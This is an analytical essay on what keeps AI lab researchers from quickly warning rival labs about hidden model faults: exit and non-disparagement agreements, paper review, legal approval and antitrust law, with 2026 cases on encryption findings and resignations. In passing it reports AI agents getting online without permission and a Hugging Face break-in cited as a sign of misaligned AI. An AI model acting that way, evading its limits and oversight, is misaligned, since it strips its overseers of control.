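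The companies' models may instead have become capable of this sort of escape at about the same time, so that the incidents themselves came close together. Anthropic or Meta may also have known about its own incident for a while and published it only when OpenAI did. The timing doesn't rule out a private call from a friend at OpenAI either. The most useful fact would be the date each company began its search. A search that began before 21 July would suggest a private tip, an alarm inside the company or a reaction to Hugging Face's notice.

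If the announcement did prompt them, both companies heard it at the same time, without needing a friend at OpenAI to tell them. But it came eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents getting online without permission. If anyone at OpenAI had known enough to phone Anthropic and Meta in May, both could have started much earlier.

### The encryption findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately" found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

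The US government is the first outsider the companies mention telling. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had since consulted officials about what to disclose and when. Outsiders cannot check how quickly the companies reported the weaknesses, because they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also withholding their methods.

Press reports give only approximate dates for the encryption findings. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times story based on unnamed sources. According to the summary, in October Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography, a common form of encryption, and in November OpenAI "largely reproduced" the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) gives the same months without naming a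 source. It adds little support because it appeared about 20 minutes after the summary and may well rest on the same Times story.

If those months are right, they put limits on how long each step took.

| Interval | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's finding to OpenAI's finding | 1 day | 60 days |
| OpenAI's finding to the government's public warning on 2 December | 2 days | 31 days |
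| Anthropic's finding to the government's public warning | 32 days | 62 days |
| Anthropic's finding to the joint statement | 35 days | 65 days |

The public therefore waited at least a month after Anthropic's discovery. This was not necessarily too long, because organisations need months to replace their encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. A few weeks of private consultation did much less harm here than they would in the Friday evening example.

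### How did each lab learn about the other's finding?

Neither the joint statement nor the press reports explain this. The word "separately" suggests that neither company helped the other, but "reproduced" could mean either that OpenAI heard about Anthropic's result and set out to repeat it, or that OpenAI later got much the same result without knowing about Anthropic's.

The government is the most likely go-between. Both companies reported to it and worked closely with it, so its officials could have seen that the two findings matched. The labs could also have learned of each other's work through direct official contact, or from a friend. They certainly knew by 5 December, when they published the statement together. They probably knew by 2 December, when three US agencies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries", since a researcher at either lab could see from the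 plural that another company had found something too. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes this sentence and explains that SI is the agencies' abbreviation for superintelligence.

A personal tie could have mattered here even if it carried only a vague hint. Such a hint would be almost useless in the Friday evening example, but in mathematics it can help a great deal just to know that a problem has a solution. If someone at Anthropic had told a friend at OpenAI that elliptic curves deserved another look, OpenAI could have set a powerful model to work on them without learning anything about Anthropic's method. No public evidence suggests that this happened. But a company might forbid even hints about such a finding, because the same hint would help an attacker who had a good enough model.

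The companies have restricted access to the findings, so fewer people could warn a friend. The companies have almost certainly told those people to keep quiet, and in the earlier example of 20 friends and one order, the chance of a warning depended mostly on whether the company gave everyone that instruction.

In 2014, a second discovery of the Heartbleed flaw made the OpenSSL team fear that the secret was out, so they announced it sooner than planned. OpenAI's result may have had a similar effect on officials in 2026, because it showed that a second company could find the weakness within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI made the related point in their statement that American labs are not the only research labs.

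### A confusing week

The public learned about the findings in a muddled order, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) sets out. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack, separate from the secret discovery, on some of the newer, post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called on organisations to upgrade to post-quantum encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

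Many people could not tell which discovery the government meant or how serious it was. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) described online fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin fell sharply. On Saturday, OpenAI, Anthropic and the government released coordinated statements to ease fears, and a US official assured people they did not need to hoard food.

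Anyone with a friend at Anthropic or OpenAI had an obvious reason to call them that week. Few people had access to the findings, so most of those friends could only have offered a guess. A guess from inside a famous lab can spread widely, and some of the week's rumours may have started that way, although Caputo and colleagues do not trace them to a source.

### Did Google DeepMind know?

Google was one of eight technology companies that publicly backed the NSA's call on 2 December, according to Caputo and colleagues. It may have received a private briefing first, but it did not need one to support an upgrade that cryptographers were already planning. Even if Google's security staff knew the details, its safety researchers at DeepMind may not have.

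Whether Anthropic and OpenAI warned Google DeepMind matters because part of the response was urgent. The two labs wrote that they were strengthening the safeguards on their models, including those they use only internally, so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. A lab can start this work within days. If Google DeepMind had an equally capable model and no warning, one of its users might have found the same weakness before the lab knew to watch for it.

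## What may a researcher who has left a lab still say?

Since 2024, researchers who leave OpenAI or Anthropic have mostly been free to criticise their old employer. Their confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal unpublished technical details, which an urgent warning would have to include. In the best-known resignations of 2026, for example, researchers drew much attention to the dangers of AI but told rival labs almost nothing that an engineer could test or fix.

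### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). She thought the equity was probably worth millions of dollars to a typical departing employee.

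*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from soon afterwards, traces the agreements to at least 2017 and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed one. A former employee who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit, replied that they had owned no equity and that only people employed after 2019 had faced a threat to their equity.

The clause covered disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, to any third party". A friend at another lab is a third party, so even a private call could have been a breach. The caller might have argued that they wanted to prevent an accident, not to harm OpenAI's reputation. But anyone who broke the agreement became liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer, so few people would want to test that argument. One signer later took legal advice and learned that the whole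 agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

The terms probably discouraged public criticism much more than private warnings. Suppose a departing researcher had $2 million in vested equity and thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel it after discovering a breach. A critical blog post, which OpenAI was sure to see, would have had an expected cost of $200,000. A private warning by phone, with a 5% chance of discovery, would have had an expected cost of $10,000.

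The day after Piper's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never used the equity provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Four days later, Vox published leaked documents. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed some of them, the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed documents with such terms. Altman's signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read every page. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

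### The reversal of May 2024

OpenAI gave way on 23 May, six days after the first report. In a memo to former employees seen by CNBC, it said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the non-solicitation clauses, which restrict leavers from recruiting their old colleagues. It would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers for new leavers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it would release former employees from theirs "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

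In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Piper named OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as someone with such an agreement and thought Anthropic's leaders probably had them too. If so, the people who run a rival lab are among those least free to repeat a warning about OpenAI in public. But Dario Amodei publicly criticised OpenAI's Pentagon deal in 2026, so any agreement he had signed did not prevent that.

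OpenAI told some people by email that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement", and released others from only two clauses. One recipient, who had gone on to work with the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Another noticed that the release did not lift the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing "OpenAI has released me" might itself have been a breach. This person asked for, and got, permission from OpenAI's human resources department to talk about it.

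At first only five people had publicly reported being released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* proposed that everyone who was free to speak should say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. The post expressed particular concern about former OpenAI staff who now evaluated or regulated AI companies, such as Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute. An official who has promised never to criticise OpenAI is much less useful when someone brings them a warning about the company.

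Piper thought OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to Piper before the memo all said afterwards that they were free. If OpenAI had released only half its former staff, the chance that six people picked at random would all have been released is under 2% (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). Piper's contacts were not a random sample, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to release them in particular. Their reports seem better evidence than the small number of public statements, since most people have little reason to announce that they may now criticise a former employer. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but human resources released those who asked.

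### Exit terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic said in 2024 that it had never made vested equity depend on a non-disparagement clause. It did include such clauses by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Companies usually offer people they dismiss or lay off some extra pay for signing a severance agreement. A leaver who refused to sign would typically have lost a few weeks' or months' salary, but not the shares they had already earned.

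Anthropic began removing these clauses from its standard agreements in June 2024. It said anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that it would not enforce the clause against people who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. It also said some older agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. At least one former employee disputed this, because their agreement had explicitly forbidden them to mention it. Anthropic later released that person from the clause entirely. Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, but at least some were just as secret.

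Less is known about Google DeepMind. One commenter on the LessWrong post, who had left both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. Alphabet had held them only to a time-limited non-solicitation clause. Others may have signed different contracts.

| | Non-disparagement clause | Secrecy about the clause | What a leaver could lose by refusing |
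|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until May 2024 | Standard and lifelong | Yes | Vested equity |
| OpenAI, from May 2024 | Not in standard papers; mutual agreements continue | Lifted for some on request | No vested equity |
| Anthropic, until June 2024 | Default in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | In at least some cases | Severance pay |
| Anthropic, from June 2024 | Leaving standard agreements; mutual agreements continue | Signers may disclose it | Not established |
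| Google DeepMind | None for one leaver | Not established | Not established |

These accounts are more than two years old, and any of the three companies could have changed its terms since. People who left in 2026 provide more recent evidence. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused both of irresponsibility in September while still owning OpenAI equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had no Anthropic equity to lose, because he left after four months and the first shares vest after six. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, published a long criticism of that company in July. Coxon and Turner either had signed no non-disparagement clause or did not expect the companies to enforce one.

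### Criticism and technical detail

A statement can break an NDA without breaking a non-disparagement clause, or the reverse. Some examples from the Friday evening case show this, if we assume that the researcher who knows about the hidden fault has since left lab A.

| What the former employee tells lab B | Does it criticise lab A? | Does it reveal lab A's information? |
|---|---|---|
| "Lab A is racing ahead recklessly" | Yes | No |
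| "Lab A's newest model has a hidden fault" | Yes | Yes |
| "This training method can cause a hidden behaviour, and here is how to test for it" | No | Yes |
| "Try this published test on your newest model" | No | Perhaps, through the choice of test |

Lab B would benefit most from the third statement, but a release from non-disparagement doesn't make that statement any safer for the speaker, because it contains no criticism of anyone. The first statement became much safer to make in 2024, but it is of little use to lab B.

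The fourth statement may be the most useful one a cautious leaver can make. It points to research anybody can read, and lab B could run the test that night. A lawyer for lab A might still object that the leaver chose that test because of something they learned at work. Trade secret law can also apply to someone who has signed nothing.

The former OpenAI employee who went on to work with METR ranked confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticising labs on safety. Criticism based on what a person saw inside a company would break their NDA anyway, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public facts. Informal pressure was another obstacle, since a lab can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Pressure on friends is a particular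 problem because the critic may need them to find out whether a danger is still present.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case helps to separate the two duties. He refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, so he never promised on his way out not to criticise the company. That June he helped to organise a group of OpenAI whistleblowers. Yet Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the newspaper report about the group: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. One possible explanation, given in the group's letter, is that agreements people had signed as a condition of working at the company kept them from saying more. Kokotajlo may also have had nothing more dramatic to tell.

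Some researchers would keep a secret even without a legal threat, because they want labs to go on trusting them. The METR researcher wanted a reputation for honouring agreements so that labs would share confidential information. This is sensible for an evaluator, whose work depends on access, and it could prevent an accident by letting outsiders examine a model early. But the people several labs trust most may therefore be the least willing to make an unauthorised call.

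### Waiting out a non-compete

Nolan reported in June 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers bound by non-competes of six to twelve months kept their normal salaries but had no active work while they waited. OpenAI's old exit papers also listed non-competition among the duties of departing staff, but Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned from OpenAI, so the company evidently did not make everyone wait.

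A clause of this kind stops a researcher from working for a rival, but not from talking to people who do. Someone waiting to join Anthropic could presumably go to workshops, read new papers and have dinner with future colleagues, as long as they kept to their NDA. Google would still be paying their salary, which is a reason to be careful about what they said. Whether they could also help a university or a non-profit evaluator would depend on the wording of the contract and on whether Google still counted them as an employee.

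During the wait, the researcher has probably lost access to Google DeepMind's systems and does not yet have access to Anthropic's, so they are unlikely to discover a new fault to warn others about and cannot easily act on a warning they receive. If ten safety researchers a year left for rivals and each waited nine months, seven or eight would be waiting at any time (10 × 0.75).

Their knowledge also goes out of date. If half of what someone knows about a lab's training methods becomes obsolete every *h* months, the share still current after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The table shows this share for three invented values of *h*.

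| Time for half the knowledge to go out of date | Still current after 6 months | Still current after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% |

The shorter periods seem more realistic for the details of a training run, and the longest for a lab's general approach. Google presumably uses the clause to cause this loss, since a rival gains less by hiring someone whose secrets are a year old. But a researcher who starts at Anthropic after twelve months will also find it harder to guess whether a newly discovered fault affects Google DeepMind's models too.

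A non-compete interferes less with warnings about slow problems. If a lab has relied on a weak safety test for years, someone who left a year ago can still explain what is wrong with it, subject to the NDA. A non-compete interferes most in cases like the Friday one, where the important fact is what lab B is training this week.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, which he also posted online, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. But he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). PC Gamer noted that the letter had four footnotes, ended with a poem and included a good deal of praise for Anthropic.

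The letter contained nothing that OpenAI's safeguards staff could have tested. Some may have wondered whether Sharma had seen a particular failure that their own models might share, and a friend could have called to ask. His NDA would have limited his answer, but "no, nothing like that" would have been reassuring and revealed little. The press covered the letter widely, and the public learned from it that someone senior in safety at Anthropic was deeply worried.

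Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI two days later in a New York Times essay. Hitzig had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users. The essay was much more specific than Sharma's letter because it connected a business decision with a particular kind of harm. Another lab considering advertisements could have used the argument when designing them, but it would have had months to do so. The essay was better suited to ChatGPT's users and to regulators, who could pressure OpenAI without knowing anything about its code.

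Hitzig, who had seen OpenAI's debate about advertising from the inside, later joined the Anthropic Institute. Any duty of confidentiality to OpenAI still applied, but the job gave Hitzig regular contact with people at a rival lab who could act on general advice.

### Coxon's posts

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

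The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

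Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. A single lab could not fix this by the following week. His fear was a forecast about how companies behave, which people outside the labs can judge for themselves, so he could share it without revealing a secret.

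Fortune's reporter complained that posts like this leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That is fair if the posts were meant as instructions, but a resignation can also change what other people are willing to say. The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so by the autumn of 2026 at least someone in a senior position there could give general warnings of this kind without leaving.

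Politicians and executives responded quickly too. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

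Coxon can't take all the credit for this, because Amodei had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and OpenAI had endorsed it, more than a month before Coxon resigned. The executives' agreement also did not commit any of them to stop a particular training run. Still, few employees have influenced public debate so much within a week of quitting, and Coxon did so without disclosing anything technical.

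### More detail under questioning

On 5 October, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testified to the New York City Council. Coxon appeared voluntarily and the other two under subpoena, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). The council was considering ten bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies paid after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

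The testimony was more specific than the resignation posts. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. Another lab could respond by checking its own recent code reviews, which might take a few days. But he had left Anthropic almost four weeks earlier, and managers elsewhere had probably noticed the same habit among their own engineers. In the published accounts of the hearing, he did not identify any particular faulty code.

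Kokotajlo said that the labs were poor at detecting misaligned AI and were getting worse. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. He had left OpenAI two years before it happened, so he depended on public information. Researchers who have been away from a lab for a while are usually in this position. They can explain why a published incident matters, but cannot easily warn anyone about an unpublished one.

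Turner revealed more about a company's internal decisions than the others did. His July essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes his attempt to influence Google's contract with the Pentagon. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight measures and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign a deal, but Turner disagreed. Google signed while, by his account, the policy staff were still reviewing the proposal.

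People at other companies could have used this information at the time. If Turner had told friends at other labs that Google was likely to sign, despite what managers told their staff, that could have helped people who had signed the February letter decide how hard to press their own leaders. The essay had the necessary detail that Coxon's posts lacked, but by July the contract was in force and the essay could only explain what had happened.

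### After the goodbye post

Public statements are a poor guide to what departing researchers tell their friends. A post that millions of people read is certain to reach the old employer's lawyers, so a sensible person leaves out anything that might break an NDA, but may be less careful on the phone. Sharma's letter and Coxon's posts are vague, but that doesn't rule out either of them having given someone a useful technical hint, although there is no public evidence that they did.

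How useful researchers remain after leaving also depends on where they go. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so he will hear less and less about either company's training. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, may still learn about new dangers through evaluations, subject to whatever confidentiality terms METR has accepted. A researcher who moves directly to a rival has the most opportunity to pass on a warning, but the old employer also has the most reason to suspect them of passing on other information.

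A researcher who has left a lab and knows a technical detail that another lab needs can ask the old employer for permission to share it. The former OpenAI employee who wanted to mention the exit agreement got permission with a single email, but by then OpenAI had publicly abandoned the clause and had nothing to gain by refusing. A lab would find it much harder to let a former employee tell a competitor about a fault in an unreleased model, and the former employee may struggle even to find a manager who will answer the request outside working hours.

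## Who must approve a warning before it leaves the company?

In the Friday evening example, the researcher at lab A would probably need approval from a manager, the security team and a lawyer before telling lab B about the fault. Communications staff and an executive might also want a say. The labs have an official route for such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum has not explained whether an ordinary researcher can use it. Staff have said that approval for research papers can be slow, but it is not known how long a lab would take to approve an urgent warning.

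### From the manager to the executives

The Frontier Model Forum expects a developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead its response to an incident. A warning to a rival would probably go to the researcher's manager first and then to those same teams. The table gives a likely order. The checks it lists are guesses based on each group's role, and any of the three labs may work differently.

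| Who decides | What they would check |
|---|---|
| Manager | Whether the fault is real, and whether lab A's own models are safe to keep running |
| Security team | Whether the details would help an attacker, and how to send them safely |
| Lawyers | Competition law, contracts, liability and share-trading rules |
| Communications staff | What customers and journalists would think if the warning leaked |
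| Executives | Whether helping lab B is worth the commercial cost |

A sceptical manager can stop a warning before it reaches a lawyer. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alarm about the company's test agents and advised that the test could continue, so there was no warning to approve.

Executives may want to keep safety knowledge within the company. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS training programme, describes a study of self-driving car companies by Sandhaus and colleagues. Interviewees regarded what their companies had learned about crashes as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". The post suggests that AI labs have similar reasons to hold back, since a lab might want a reputation as the only safe one, or expect to gain when regulation tightens and its rivals are unprepared. It also gives respectable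 reasons for waiting, such as the risk that an early, uncertain result will cause a false alarm.

Whether the approvers review a warning one after another or all at once could matter as much as how careful they are. Suppose each of the five takes six hours on average to answer, with random and independent waits. If they review it one after another, approval takes 30 hours on average, so a researcher who asks at 8 p.m. on Friday can expect an answer at about 2 a.m. on Sunday. The chance of an answer by 8 p.m. on Saturday is 37%. If all five start at once, the average falls to about 14 hours (6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)), and the chance of an answer by 8 p.m. on Saturday rises to 91%.

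A real lab would fall somewhere in between, because a lawyer can't assess a fault that nobody has confirmed. Starting the reviews together also doesn't prevent refusals, since any one of the five reviewers can still say no.

### How long do research papers wait?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its review of research papers. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. Nolan reported that DeepMind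 replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

The Friday finding would help a competitor and expose a weakness in a product, so a reviewer used to these rules would have two reasons to hesitate. But the embargo applied to publication, so DeepMind could still have shared information with another lab privately. It also allowed some safety work to be published, such as the chain-of-thought position paper that DeepMind staff co-wrote later that year.

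Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how freely its researchers can publish. One former employee, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Steven Adler, another former employee, also met resistance to work that drew attention to the risk of human extinction. Leo Gao, who still worked there, thought OpenAI published most of its research on such risks, but said a typical colleague might feel more pressure than Gao did. A former member of the technical staff recalled that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish.

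According to the closed-door post, a former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Requiring a solution would be a bad rule for urgent warnings, because other labs may need to hear about a problem before anyone has solved it.

Anthropic looks best in these accounts. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the same author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher there described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things", and thought the effort of writing up work often held it back. The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because its accounts come from people who worked there at the time, while OpenAI's harshest critics had left.

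None of these people said how long the delay was at OpenAI or Anthropic. The only figure is DeepMind's six months, which applied to a particular class of papers. Much safety work may also have gone unpublished just because its authors were busy. In a July 2025 account of working at OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen said that most of the safety work there was never published and that the company should do more to publish it, but he did not blame the reviewers.

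Review may do more harm by discouraging requests than by blocking them. The former employee who described the "enormous apparatus" said it affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on a paper that won't get clearance. A researcher with an urgent warning could also quickly decide not to ask. If their last three requests to publish took weeks and came back full of comments about tone, asking for permission to call a competitor at the weekend will seem pointless.

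A private warning is easier to approve than a paper because the public won't read it, but harder because it goes straight to the people best able to exploit it commercially. The public may ignore a paper about a fault in a training method anyway.

### Why the lawyers take charge

Under attorney–client privilege, American companies can keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers out of court if the exchanges were made to seek or give legal advice. Companies therefore often ask lawyers to run the investigation of a serious incident, so that the reports engineers write for them may be privileged too. The privilege does not cover the facts in those reports. A lab can't hide a fault by describing it to a lawyer, but it may be able to withhold an engineer's frank memo to that lawyer about who should have noticed it.

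Lab A would usually lose this protection if it gave the memo to lab B, although companies with a common legal interest can sometimes keep the protection. A researcher's own message to a friend would not be privileged, and a court could order either company to hand it over. A phone call leaves less evidence, but lab B's engineers would want the test in writing.

Such a message would also show that lab A knew about the fault by a certain date. Suppose lab A warned a competitor on Friday and its own customers ten days later, and one of those customers suffered harm in between. The customer's lawyers could use the message against lab A. Silence is risky too, since a company that knew of a danger and told nobody may look even worse. But lab A's lawyers represent only lab A, so when advising it they consider harm to lab B's users mainly if somebody might blame lab A for it.

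Lawyers also have to preserve evidence, because a US company must keep the relevant records once a lawsuit is likely. An engineer may instead want to retrain the faulty model and delete the old copy. In the Hugging Face case, one company went to the police and the other brought in outside lawyers, so both had reason to control what staff sent out.

By the autumn of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, was to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over potential harm to consumers, as Ruberry reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). A lawyer who expects investigators to read the company's messages will want to see any admission of a dangerous fault before anyone sends it. The lawyer may also ask whether telling lab B would require lab A to file a report with a regulator.

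### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits in each case.

A warning that only describes the fault and the test for it should be fairly safe, because lab B can still compete as freely as before. The call becomes riskier if the two friends discuss when their companies will release their next models, and much riskier if they agree that both should wait. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that a joint limit on releases could resemble a restriction of output, which may be illegal whatever the reason for it. A researcher could propose such a limit without realizing it, by saying something as natural as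 "We're holding ours until it's fixed, and you should too" to a friend.

The same article argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let technical researchers contact their counterparts directly. In late 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance. A company can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months. Employees of leading developers frequently mention their lawyers' antitrust worries in off-the-record meetings. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious legal teams would be unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". The article's writers helped develop a bill on this subject, which gives them an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but their description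 of how company lawyers behave is believable.

Fear of antitrust enforcement can be enough to deter companies from collaborating, as Lawfare argued in March 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics added that most of the damage lies in collaborations that companies never start. Its example is a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models already on sale. The two companies may have left out unreleased models because of antitrust worries, but they may equally have not wanted to show a competitor what they were about to launch.

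On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. He cited airlines as an industry whose members help one another with safety (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The previous week, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

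The two companies were probably talking about different things. Exchanging safety findings is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, and most of the hostility has been toward a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but proposed a way to structure safety talks between the labs.

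Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Heartbleed case supports him. Engineers passed that warning between companies in the spring of 2014, when lawyers were still advising some firms that sharing information about cyber threats with competitors might break antitrust law. The two federal agencies published a statement that April to reassure such firms. However, Cloudflare was hardly a direct competitor of Google, which makes the case weaker evidence for joint work between rivals.

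Competition law therefore seems to justify a ten-minute briefing from a lawyer on what the researcher shouldn't discuss, but not a ban on the Friday call. The delay comes from finding a lawyer at the weekend who is confident enough to give that briefing.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make the advice easier to give. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Google supports, lists six kinds of AI risk that companies could share information about. One is a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system, which might well include a hidden behaviour that passes the usual tests. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to deal with such a risk. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration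 on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

In September 2026, Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the bill already contained the Schiff–Banks text, but called the odds of any AI proposal passing that year slim. If that text became law, it would protect lab A against antitrust claims but would not release the researcher from a confidentiality agreement.

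Export rules could also delay a call. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Just Security notes that the US government had placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days earlier in the year. A researcher in San Francisco may therefore also need a lawyer to check the export rules before describing a training method to a friend at Google DeepMind in London.

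### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, which gives its lawyers another reason to control private warnings. US law forbids people to trade on important non-public information that they or their source had a duty to keep confidential. Courts can also punish a source who gained something by passing the information on, and they can count a gift of information to a friend as such a gain.

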